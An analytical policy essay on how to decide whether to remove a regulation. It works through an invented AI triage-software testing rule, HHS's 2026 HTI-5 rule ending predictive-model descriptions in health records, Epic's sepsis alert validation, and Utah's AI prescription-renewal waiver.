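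Knowing a rule's purpose isn't enough to justify removing it. When the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69, the rule on computer evidence, it understood the rule's purpose but misjudged how visible computer errors would be. Reviewers therefore need to ask both why a rule was made, as Chesterton advised, and what harm its removal would now allow.

### Eight questions in order

A reviewer can answer the early questions in this list without collecting new data, and the answers may end the review. For example, if nobody can name a failure that the rule prevents, there is no protective effect to measure.

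1. Which failure could the rule stop?
2. At which step would it stop that failure?
3. How often does it catch a real fault?
4. Which other safeguards would catch the same fault?
5. Would users notice the fault before it did harm?
6. Who relies on the rule besides the people who pay for it?
7. Which parts of the rule do the work, and which are only form?
8. Does automation remove a human brake that the rule took for granted?

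To see how the questions work, suppose a rule lets hospitals buy a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency only after an outside laboratory has tested it. The health agency wrote the rule in the 1990s, when such programs were simple point scores, to check that they added the points correctly. The laboratory runs each program on 1,000 stored patient records and compares the rankings with what happened to the patients.

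### From the failure to the step that stops it

The original purpose of this rule has gone, because modern programs don't make mistakes in addition. A reviewer who read only its preamble would put it on the list for repeal. A better test is to go through the known failure modes and ask whether the rule could do anything about each. The laboratory test can't stop drift, because it happens only once. It could stop poor accuracy on unfamiliar patients, such as when a program trained mostly on younger adults ranks old people who are having a heart attack without chest pain as not urgent. The answer has to be about this specific, because nobody can trace or count a failure described only as "unsafe AI".

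Agencies already use AI to search for rules to cut. ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023) supports using it to find outdated or redundant rules and wrong cross-references, but ACUS did not address whether a program should pick out rules to change or eliminate, because the risks were still unclear. In 2025 Trump's cost-cutting taskforce, DOGE, used AI to find targets for deregulation. According to FedScoop (2026), a House bill would have OMB run a yearly AI search for redundant and outdated rules and leave the decision on each one to the agency. A search for outdated text would find the laboratory rule. If asked, the same program could probably also suggest failures that the rule might prevent, and do this for thousands of rules.

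The next step is to write down the whole path from fault to harm. Suppose a company trains a program on too few old patients and a hospital buys it. An 80-year-old woman arrives feeling only tired and sick, the program ranks her last, nobody checks on her, and she is treated too late. The laboratory can prevent this before the purchase, but only if its records include enough patients like her, someone compares the rankings with the outcomes, and a bad result blocks the sale. If the laboratory has 1,000 records and one in 500 is from such a patient, it will see only two of them and could easily miss a program that gets half of these cases wrong.

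If a link is missing, the requirement catches nothing and is waste, however terrible the failure would be. Measuring code coverage on a neural network is an example. In the present case, every link exists but one is weak, so the reviewer has to count the failures the requirement catches.

### Counting what the rule catches

A catch is a real fault that someone found because of the rule, and the company then had to fix the product or keep it off the market. For example, an FDA hold on radiology software counts as a catch only if the company changed something as a result.

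Suppose the laboratory's files show that last year it found serious faults in four programs, which the companies then fixed. Hospitals later found serious faults in six programs that had passed. The laboratory therefore caught four of the ten programs known to have serious faults, or 40%. Those ten were 5% of the 200 programs it tested.

Other faults may remain undiscovered. If there were six more, the catch rate would be only 25%, and 8% of programs would be faulty. The number of catches would still be four, so undiscovered faults don't affect what the rule is worth. They do matter for improving it, because a low catch rate suggests that a better test would find more.

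If no such files exist, the agency can plant faults. It could send the laboratory 40 programs with known defects, mixed in with the ordinary ones, without telling the staff which they are. In 2015, undercover government testers reportedly got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A count of confiscated items could not have revealed those failures. The weakness of this method is that planted faults may be harder or easier to find than real ones.

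Outsiders often can't evaluate a rule's effects for an agency. American Action Forum's *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review* (2022) reports that agencies often fail to disclose all the assumptions and methods behind their estimates of a rule's effects, so researchers struggle to compare the estimates with what happened. In 2014, the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended that agencies state measurable results for a new rule and plan how to collect the data, but that came too late for rules from the 1990s.

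### Other safeguards, and whether anyone would notice

A fault that the rule catches might have been caught without it. Another safeguard counts as a substitute control only if it stops the same fault, acts before the harm, and remains after the rule is removed. Lawsuits don't qualify, because a patient can sue only after the injury. A hospital's own check before purchase might qualify, but not if the hospital only reads and accepts the laboratory's report.

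The best evidence comes from giving the other safeguards the same cases. The agency could send the unrepaired versions of the four faulty programs to a few hospitals and see how many they reject. It should repeat this check whenever another safeguard is removed. Suppose the laboratory and the hospitals would each catch the same four faults. Either test looks redundant while the other exists, but if the agency drops the laboratory test and an accreditation body drops the hospital test, all four faults get through. This could easily happen when a removal mandate has many bodies cutting rules at the same time.

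Users are also a safeguard when they can spot a device's errors, and the FDA considers this in deciding which devices to exempt. A nurse who sees a grey, sweating man at the bottom of the list will probably move him up. But the tired woman of 80 looks well enough to wait, and staff would see the pattern only by comparing many patients, as with the breast biopsies.

Reviewers should be suspicious when a company simply assumes that users would notice a problem and react in time, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX's pilots. A company with a tool that ranks patients could cheaply test this by showing 50 nurses a set of rankings, some of them wrong, and counting how many errors they correct, as researchers did with radiologists and mammograms.

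### Who else uses the rule, and what it could do without

People who pay for a rule will answer a request for comments, but the reviewer has to look for the people who benefit from it. A good way to start is to find out who uses what the rule produces. In the example, the laboratory's reports may go to small hospitals that have no statistician and rely on them to choose between products. An investigator may need a report years later to find out what a company knew. Fujitsu kept its log of Horizon's errors for its own purposes, but the sub-postmasters ended up needing it far more.

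Removing the rule may also just shift its cost to others. If 100 small hospitals each had to spend $40,000 a year on tests that the laboratory used to do for everyone, they would pay $4 million a year in total, which a reviewer who counted only the companies' savings would miss. In 2021 ACUS suggested considering people's reliance on a rule, along with investors' expectations, but mainly as a reason to review the rule less often. Patients rely on the laboratory test without having heard of it, so they make no investments based on it and submit no comments. A reviewer could ask patient groups, hospital associations and coroners what they would do without the rule.

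The reviewer can separate a rule's function from its form by restating it without mentioning paper, a particular technology or any person who is not essential to it. Here the function might be that someone outside the company runs the program on patients it has never seen and can stop the sale. Anything in the rule that doesn't serve that function is a candidate for removal. If the agency also requires a bound paper copy of each file, at $5,000 per program, and nobody opens it, dropping the copy would save $1 million a year without reducing protection. ACUS sensibly tells agencies to make such easy changes without waiting for a full review.

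The same exercise can show that a rule is too weak. The laboratory's 1,000 records are also a matter of form, and adding 2,000 records of older patients might raise the catch rate at little cost. Some critics complain that agencies reviewing old rules tend to weaken or eliminate them and seldom consider strengthening them. The exercise can also only compare a rule with alternatives that somebody has thought of.

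### The missing human

The last question can change the answers to the earlier ones. When the agency wrote its rule, a nurse saw every patient within minutes of arrival, whatever the program's ranking. The rule doesn't mention nurses because nobody imagined an emergency department without one at the door. If hospitals now let the program send patients straight to a queue, they remove the person who would have caught many of its errors. The rule's wording and the laboratory's catch rate stay the same, but the laboratory's work becomes more valuable because fewer of the errors it catches would otherwise be caught.

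Reviewers should ask how people use the system now and how they will use it over the next few years. They can ask who currently looks at each case, how many cases that person handles a day, and what would make them stop. They should then scale the answers up to the new volume of cases, as in the example of the benefits office that stopped payments automatically.

### Putting the answers together

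The answers fit into one comparison. Keep the rule if

N × p × c × (1 − s) × H > the yearly cost of compliance and delay.

N is the number of products the rule covers in a year, p is the share of them with a serious fault, and c is the catch rate, so N × p × c is the number of faults caught. Other controls would have caught a share s of these anyway, so multiplying by (1 − s) leaves the faults that would be caught only because of the rule. H is the average harm from one fault that gets through.

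In the example, N is 200, p is 5% and c is 40%, which gives four catches a year. Suppose each fault would do $30 million of harm, equivalent to a little over two deaths at the roughly $13 million per life the US Department of Transportation used in 2024. Without the paper copies, the rule costs $250,000 per program in fees, staff time and delay, or $50 million a year. The cost of delay should include the harm to patients who wait longer for a good program, adjusted for how quickly hospitals would have bought it.

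| | A nurse still reassesses every patient | The program sorts patients alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of catches that other controls would make anyway (s) | 80% | 50% |
| Catches a year that only the rule makes | 0.8 | 2 |
| Harm prevented a year | $24 million | $60 million |
| Cost of the rule a year | $50 million | $50 million |
| Result | Replace it | Keep it |

The same test of the same programs is worth keeping in one kind of hospital but not the other. The two sides are equal when s is about 58%.

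A verdict of "replace it" still leaves $24 million of harm to prevent, so any safeguard that prevented the same harm for less would be worth having. Testing a random quarter of the programs would cost $12.5 million and prevent only $6 million of harm, unless the threat of a test kept the other companies careful. Testing only the riskiest programs might work. If three-quarters of the catches that matter came from 40 programs by companies new to the field, testing only those would cost $10 million and prevent $18 million of harm. The agency would first have to check its files to confirm this pattern, since the FDA found that radiology companies with earlier clearances still had trouble with their next product.

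Estimates will rarely be this precise. If the laboratory caught 16 of 40 planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. With s at 50%, the rule would then prevent between $38 million and $83 million in harm, a range too wide to show whether it pays for itself. The break-even catch rate is one-third. If the laboratory kept catching 40%, it would take a little over 200 planted faults to be confident that the true rate is above one-third.

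When there is no estimate for one of the numbers, the reviewer can calculate what it would have to be for the rule to break even. If s is 80%, the rule breaks even when a fault does $62.5 million of harm. Debating whether a fault in a triage program is that harmful is more useful than debating whether the rule is "burdensome". Some harms, such as a wrongful conviction, have no sensible price. In those cases the reviewer should report the number of faults prevented alongside the cost and leave the judgement to an accountable official. The formula also counts a dollar the same whoever loses it, so it can favour removing a rule that costs wealthy companies a little more than it saves poor patients. The reviewer should therefore state who bears the rule's cost and who benefits from it.

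### When a rule has caught nothing

Companies often argue against a requirement by saying it has never found a problem. HHS relied on a similar argument in 2021, when it proposed exempting devices that had few or no problem reports. An empty record is stronger evidence of waste when the requirement has had many chances to find a problem.

At $250,000 per review and $30 million per fault, the laboratory rule breaks even if 0.83% of reviews, or one in 120, find a fault that nothing else would have caught. By the 3/n bound that aviation engineers face, it takes about 360 reviews in a row without a catch to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that. This laboratory would need almost two years. A rule that exactly paid for itself would have about a 19% chance of catching nothing in a year of 200 reviews, and a 66% chance in a run of 50. (If other controls would have made half of the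 catches, the break-even rate for all catches doubles and 180 reviews are enough.)

That calculation assumes that the record shows everything the rule did, and there are several reasons why it might not.

Companies may fix faults before submitting their programs because they know the laboratory will test them. Suppose that ten of the 200 programs would be faulty without the rule, and that companies find and repair six of them while preparing for the test. The laboratory receives the other four and catches 40% of them, or 1.6 a year. The rule therefore stops 7.6 faults a year, worth $114 million with s at 50%. If the agency counted only the laboratory's catches, worth $24 million, the rule would look like waste. To estimate how many faults companies fix beforehand, the agency could ask for their test results from before submission, or compare these programs with similar ones that don't need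 a test. Harrison.ai's comparison between American and European products could serve this purpose if someone measured how accurate the extra European findings are.

Deterrence is harder to see because it leaves no product to examine. A rule may keep a company with a poor program out of the market, but it may also keep out a company with a good program and little money. A comparison of protection and waste should therefore count deterrence on both sides.

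Under-reporting, as with missed tumours, hides the harm from faults that get through, so both p and H look smaller than they are. The remedy is to check a random sample of cases instead of waiting for complaints.

The hardest cases are rare disasters. Suppose a different kind of software could cause $1 billion of harm if it failed, and that reviewing it also costs $250,000 per product. The review would pay for itself if it stopped one such failure in 4,000 products. To rule out that success rate from the record alone, an agency would need 12,000 reviews that caught no such failure. At 200 reviews a year that would take 60 years, and the software would have changed beyond recognition by then.

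A reviewer can learn more about rules like this by tracing the mechanism and planting faults than by reading the record. Two brokers might have identical records because their order limits have never blocked anything. One limit is a little above the largest order the desk ever sends, while the other, like Merrill Lynch's, is many times what the stock trades in a day. Sending an obviously oversized order through a test system would show in a few minutes which limit protects anybody.

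### The opposite mistake

These explanations are true of some rules, but a determined official could use them to defend any rule. If a rule has caught nothing, the official can say that companies are fixing their faults in advance. If there is no sign of that, the official can say that the rule is deterring bad products, or that the harm is under-reported or still to come. A useless rule would produce the same record. Since nobody can prove that a rule will never prevent anything, an agency that waited for proof would never remove a rule, and money and time would keep going to useless rules instead of to something that works. In the triage example, $50 million a year would pay for several hundred nurses.

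Each explanation of a rule's results should come with a prediction that a reviewer can check. If companies repair their programs because of the test, there should be faulty early versions and engineers who remember the repairs. If the rule deters bad products, some should turn up in places without the rule. If harm goes unreported, it should appear in a random sample. A defender who can't name any evidence that would count against the rule isn't offering evidence for it. The same standard applies to a critic who attributes every catch to an overcautious reviewer. Both should state their predictions before the agency collects the data.

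For rare disasters, a rule's defender should at least be able to describe how a fault would lead to harm and at which step the rule would prevent it. A rule with a catch rate of zero isn't justified, however large the harm H. Without this condition, anyone could justify any requirement by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

Some uncertainty will remain, and it doesn't automatically favour keeping the rule. Suppose the reviewer of the triage rule can't tell whether s is 50% or 80%. Dropping the rule by mistake would cost a net $10 million a year, the difference between $60 million of harm and $50 million of savings. Keeping it by mistake would cost a net $26 million a year. If those are the only possibilities, the reviewer should keep the rule as it stands only if the chance that s is 50% is at least 72%. Other numbers could favour keeping the rule, for example if a bad program, once installed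 in hundreds of hospitals, took years to remove.

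## A worked review of health record software

The triage rule is an invented example, but in October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finished a real review that raised most of the same questions. It covered electronic health records, the software hospitals use to keep charts, order drugs and display alerts. HHS's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software against a list of criteria. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. HHS has estimated that certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

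Since January 2025, one criterion has covered AI. If a certified record came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, the developer had to disclose 31 facts about the tool. ONC has now ended that requirement.

### What an outside test of Epic's sepsis alert found

Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, built a sepsis alert into its product. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although the FDA had not reviewed it. According to Epic's own documents, the model's accuracy was 0.76 to 0.83, measured as the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. On this common measure, random guessing would get 0.5.

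In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. They set the alert threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
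| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, two-thirds of the total, and 88% of its alerts were for patients who didn't have it. Doctors were looking for sepsis too, so they may have caught some of the patients it missed. For the same reason, the alert added little, flagging only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it, which the researchers had not done. The researchers had also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which probably explains part of the gap. But a buyer who knew only Epic's figures would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

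In 2022 Epic revised the model and began recommending that each hospital train it on its own data, STAT reported. A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that the original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over a whole hospital stay, but only 53% before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Its score partly reflected what doctors already suspected. A hospital that buys the current version can't rely on either study and needs a new outside test.

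### The 31 facts

In December 2023 ONC issued the HTI-1 rule, which required developers of certified health record software to describe the predictive tools they supplied. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the facts they had to disclose, including who funded a tool's development, what it should and should not be used for, and what data the developer used to train and test it. The rule also covered outside validation, performance, and the developer's plans for monitoring and updates. Developers had to analyse and reduce each tool's risks as well.

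The rule did not require an outside test. If nobody had done one, the developer could state that the information was not available. A description of Epic's alert written in 2020 might therefore have listed Epic's own flattering figures and no outside validation. That gap could have protected patients only if a buyer noticed it and asked why. After 2021, the description should have included Michigan's result or a similar one.

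### From 34 cuts to 14

In December 2025 ONC proposed the HTI-5 rule, citing Executive Order 14192, the ten-for-one order. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* covers 41 of the 60 criteria, with 34 to remove and seven to revise. The 34 include multi-factor login, encryption and tamper-resistant logs. ONC wanted to keep the criterion that included the model descriptions, but cut it down.

Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* summarises ONC's argument that several of these criteria should be removed because they no longer did much to promote interoperability, the exchange of data between systems, and because the market or other rules could deal with them better. But ONC had adopted the multi-factor login criterion for security, and the safety-enhanced design criterion, which made developers test important screens on users, to prevent mistakes. Neither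 had much to do with exchanging data, so ONC was judging them by a goal they weren't adopted to serve.

HHS took comments until 27 February 2026. AMIA (2026), an association of medical informatics specialists, wanted gradual refinement and warned that developers could unbundle functions that had been part of the certified product. Drummond Group, a certification company, noted instead in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* that removing a criterion ends the required testing but developers can keep the feature.

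ONC released the final rule on 26 October, and it takes effect on 28 December, apart from some changes due later. It removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. ONC decided against 20 of the removals it had proposed, 13 of which concerned privacy and security.

| Requirement | Proposal | Final rule | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model descriptions and risk management | End | Ended | Little use by clinicians, benefits too small for the cost, few developers covered, other agencies responsible |
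| 13 privacy and security criteria | Remove | Kept | Hospitals would have to check these features themselves, and developers might drop them |
| Safety-enhanced design | Remove | Kept, but developers attest to it instead of running formal user tests | Keep a baseline for usability |
| Quality management system | Remove | Kept | Keep a baseline for quality |

The reasons in the last two rows are thin. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes these criteria only as usability and quality management "baselines" that regulators preserved. The quality criterion mostly requires a developer to identify the system it uses to manage quality, so keeping it costs little but probably catches few problems.

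The case for the privacy criteria is much clearer. According to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), healthcare providers feared having to check for themselves whether each product had these features. Small and rural providers worried most because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. The criteria also incidentally protect against AI failures. For example, a tamper-resistant audit log can also record an AI agent's changes to a patient's chart. ONC had proposed dropping the log requirement just as developers were starting to put agents into health records.

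Even the companies that pay for certification did not want every cut. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record developers, was pleased that ONC had adopted many of its recommendations and dropped some proposals the association had raised concerns about. ONC's separate changes to the rules against withholding health data are on hold for the same reason.

### ONC's reasons for ending the descriptions

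ONC first objected that clinicians made little use of the descriptions under the pressure of patient care. At the proposal stage, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The requirement had then been in force for less than a year, which is very little time to demonstrate utility.

The rule placed a real burden on developers. Gayed explains that they had to build a screen for each predictive tool and keep its contents current through every software release. Gayed's newsletter recommends shares in a health record company, which gives Gayed a reason to like the rule, but the description of the work seems fair. ONC also noted that the requirement applied to a fairly limited group of developers. A company selling a sepsis alert outside certified software didn't have to comply, so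 the rule put certified developers at a disadvantage without covering every tool a hospital might buy.

The whole rule is expected to save $108.1 million a year. Pennic reports a total of $1.55 billion, which is what those savings are worth today if they continue forever and future savings count for 7% less each year. About half of that total comes from savings after the first ten years. ONC's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* estimated that the December proposal would save $1.53 billion. The estimate therefore rose slightly even though ONC gave up 20 of its 34 planned removals. Either the 20 criteria cost developers very little, which would be a good argument for keeping them, or ONC changed how it calculated the savings.

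A reviewer would need to know how much of the savings came from the model descriptions, because the total covers everything from family health histories to testing plans. They would also have to subtract the cost of work that moves to hospitals. If 5,000 hospitals each spent 50 hours a year getting the same facts from their suppliers, at $100 an hour, the work would cost $25 million a year. Hospitals that didn't do this work would save the money but lose the protection.

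ONC's remaining reason was that algorithm safety should be left to the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Neither is a full substitute. Nonalgorithmic points out that the FDA doesn't review many of the tools inside health records, and in January 2026 the agency widened that gap by relaxing its policy on decision-support software. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to look for tools that could treat patients differently by race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce that risk. An alert that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases in every group of patients could satisfy the rule. To comply, hospitals also need facts from the developer that were in the descriptions.

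### Who reads a model description

The main objection to the rule is about who reads the descriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters opposed ending them, and some argued that hospital managers, buyers and safety teams were the real audience. The wording of the old rule supports this argument. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the official text of the criterion, lets "a limited set of identified users" choose which tools to activate, and HTI-1 also gave a limited set of users access to the descriptions. In *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, also expected organisations to use the facts in the descriptions to judge whether a tool was fair, valid and safe.

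But HHS had also promoted the rule in 2023 as a way for clinical users to assess the algorithms behind their decisions. It was fair for ONC to check whether the rule had done this and conclude that it had not. ONC's mistake was to treat its finding about clinical users as if it applied to every reader.

Counting how often people open a description can mislead, because one reader may decide for thousands of patients. Suppose a safety committee at Michigan had opened the sepsis alert's description ten times before deciding whether to use the tool. The hospital would have logged one view for every 697 of the 6,971 patients with alerts. That rate would make the description look like a failure, even if reading it had led the committee to reject the tool.

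There is little evidence on how buyers used the descriptions. Pennic, Gayed and Nonalgorithmic all report ONC's conclusion about clinicians, but none gives a count. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyses the closest evidence, a 2023 survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got them from their record supplier. Among the users, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. The 39% that had not tested accuracy depended on what the developer told them. The survey came before the requirement, so it can't show whether the descriptions helped.

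ONC could have found out with little effort whether people used the descriptions of predictive tools. Developers could have counted views of the descriptions by job title, and ONC could have asked 100 hospitals for the minutes of meetings at which they chose a predictive tool. If none of those minutes mentioned a description, the case for ending the requirement would be much stronger than it is now.

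### The eight questions applied

The same questions that a reviewer would ask about the triage rule also work for the descriptions and for safety-enhanced design.

| Question | Model descriptions (ended) | Safety-enhanced design (kept, with attestation) |
|---|---|---|
| Which failure? | A hospital uses a tool that works badly on its patients | A confusing screen leads a doctor to order the wrong dose |
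| At which step? | Purchase or later review, if somebody reads the facts and acts | Before release, if a test user makes the mistake and the developer fixes the screen |
| Catch rate | Unknown | Unknown |
| Other safeguards | The FDA for some tools, local tests, contracts | Local trials, pharmacists who check orders |
| Would users notice? | Rarely, since a missed case produces no alert | Often if the screen is awkward, less often if the wrong order looks normal |
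| Who else relies on it? | Safety committees, small hospitals, researchers | Buyers and researchers who compare published test results |
| Function and form | The facts are the function; the screen inside the record is form | Watching clinicians use the product is the function; the report's format is form |
| Missing human brake | Matters more if a tool acts on its score without a doctor | Matters more if software fills in orders for a doctor to approve |

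Although the catch rate is missing, a break-even calculation can still help in judging the descriptions. Even if they accounted for the entire cost of $108.1 million a year, they would pay for themselves by preventing about eight deaths a year nationally, at the $13 million per life used for the triage rule. Their share of the cost must be smaller, so the threshold is lower. Eight deaths is few compared with the hundreds of thousands of Americans who die with sepsis each year. But to prevent each death, a committee must read the description, choose a better tool or change how the hospital uses the old one, and so reach a patient whom the staff would otherwise have missed. Michigan's 183 patients suggest that reaching such patients is difficult.

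ONC kept the safety-enhanced design criterion, but it may have kept the wrong part. The old criterion required developers to run formal usability tests on critical functions, such as ordering drugs, and publish the results (Docnotes, *Deregulating Health IT Safety*, 2026). Gayed reports that developers will now attest to their design process instead. An attestation makes someone answerable, but it doesn't show whether a screen confuses users, as a usability test can.

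The old tests had weaknesses too. If a screen misleads one user in ten, a test with ten people has a 65% chance that at least one of them will be misled. If it misleads one in 50, the chance is 18%, but a hospital that processes 1,000 orders a day on that screen would still get about 20 wrong orders a day. *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards* (Ratwani, Benda and colleagues, 2015) examined reports from 41 developers and found that 63% had tested with fewer than the standard 15 people and 34% had not stated their design process as the rule required.

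Usability faults also got through certification. In *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Association With Patient Harm*, Howe, Adams and colleagues (2018) searched 1.7 million safety reports, mostly from Pennsylvania, and found 557 that explicitly suggested a record's usability had contributed to possible harm. They classed two of these as events that could have required an intervention to keep the patient alive or could have led to death. The total of 557 is probably far too low, because staff seldom name the software company in a safety report. It also doesn't show how many faults the tests had caught. Developers published their test scores but didn't have to list the screens they changed as a result. Without that list, nobody can tell whether the test ONC replaced with a signature was useful or just a more expensive formality.

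### The best case for each side

ONC's best case is that a description is only a developer's account of its own product, which certifiers did not check for accuracy. They checked only that the software could display the facts. They can verify encryption or multi-factor login, which is a principled reason to keep those criteria and drop the descriptions. A page of 31 facts may even reassure a hospital that ought to test the tool itself. Hospitals that want the information can demand it in a contract. Nonalgorithmic quotes the national coordinator, Tom Keane, as wanting certification to "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". With fewer fixed requirements, smaller developers may also find it easier to enter a market that a few large companies dominate.

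The opponents' best argument is that ONC accepted their reasoning about privacy and then ignored it for AI. If a rural hospital can't negotiate for encryption, it can't negotiate for validation results either, and only the developer knows how it trained and tested the model. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the descriptions to nutrition labels and argued that they can reveal whether a tool is likely to produce biased or wrong results. Dietitians and journalists read nutrition labels closely even though few shoppers do, which gives manufacturers a reason to improve their recipes. Similarly, some developers may have commissioned an outside test to avoid leaving part of the description blank, though nobody has measured this effect.

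The opponents are right that buyers need facts about predictive tools, and ONC is right that developers should not have to build screens inside the record to show them. ONC already publishes a list of certified products, where developers had to post their usability results. It could have dropped the display requirement and let developers post one page there for each tool, with the outside test results, the training population and the monitoring plan. Developers would save most of the engineering work, and a buyer at a small hospital could compare two sepsis alerts without negotiating with either company.

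## Removing a rule in stages and watching the result

On 28 December 2026 the requirement to describe predictive tools in health records ends for every developer at once. After that date no comparable group will still be under the old rule, so it will be hard to tell what difference the rule made. An agency that doesn't know what a rule prevents can often loosen the rule in a way that helps it find out.

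### Six ways to loosen a rule

An agency can repeal a rule outright, waive it for particular companies, or relax it in a supervised trial, often called a sandbox. It can also loosen the rule in stages, or replace it with a performance standard, which sets the required result but not the method. It can also repeal the rule but set a trigger, a condition that would bring it back.

| Method | What people measure | Who measures it | What stops it | How it fails |
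|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright repeal | Often nothing | Outsiders, if anyone | A new rule | Harm is slow or hidden, and nobody is left under the old rule for comparison |
| Waiver | Whatever the company must report | Mostly the company | Expiry or withdrawal | The company grades itself, and officials renew out of habit |
| Sandbox | Errors and benefits under agreed conditions | The company and the regulator | The regulator's decision | Users are few and cooperative, and the regulator wants a success |
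| Staged loosening | Errors that checkers find at each stage | The checkers | A failed stage | The fault is too rare or too slow to appear before the next stage |
| Performance standard | Whether the result meets the target | The company or an outside tester | Enforcement | The target leaves out a function that nobody had noticed |
| Repeal with a trigger | One chosen indicator | A body named in the repeal | The trigger | The indicator misses the harm, or the old checkers have gone |

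An agency learns from an outright repeal only if somebody already counts the harm. Louisiana stopped requiring most adult motorcyclists to wear helmets in 1999. Police kept counting deaths, which rose, and the legislature restored the rule in 2004. When England repealed section 69, nobody was counting convictions that were based on faulty software.

To write a performance standard, an agency first has to decide what the old rule was for, as the SEC did when it let brokers use an audit trail instead of unalterable storage. But an agency can't set a target for incidental protection it doesn't know the old rule provided.

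### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

Utah is trying a mix of waivers, sandboxes and staged loosening. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend state rules for a company while it collects data. The Utah Department of Commerce says a 12-month test is meant to provide evidence before the law changes permanently.

The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Utah signed it in October 2025 and, under the terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), does not enforce its licensing laws when the AI renews an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Since January 2026, patients have been able to renew about 190 drugs for $4 each, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?*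 (2026). Utah can waive only its own laws. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

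Supervision loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic reports monthly on how often the AI and the doctors agree, and either side can end the agreement at any time. The waiver lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic described the service as running in November 2026, so the state has presumably extended the waiver.

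The agreement's weak point is that its benchmarks have no pass marks, unlike those in a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. It lists what Doctronic will measure, such as how often the AI agrees with doctors, but no result would oblige anyone to stop. The waiver also exempts the AI from the duty to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to them. Doctronic must log the system's decisions, but a patient who was harmed would also find a medical record useful.

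### What the old requirement also did

Utah waived a rule that determines who may prescribe. The rule also protects patients incidentally, by periodically bringing them back to someone who might notice a change. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after its launch, regards each renewal as a fresh clinical assessment. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that in April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot, warning that without contact with a physician, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

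State officials refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still checking every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from May, makes a fuller argument, comparing the pilot with ordinary practice rather than with an ideal visit. Covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill based on their own records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

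This is the right comparison, and the old check may turn out to have done little. But the office also accepted that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is mainly what the pilot covers. In a JAMA Internal Medicine article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, researchers write that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," and the AI has only the record of which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, without the blood tests or doctors' notes.

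The office decided to encourage patients to share their health records without requiring it, reasoning in part that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine blood tests. But the list includes several such medicines. The same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory results for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure pill, and three drugs that prevent clots, all of which are on the list. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors set by blood test.

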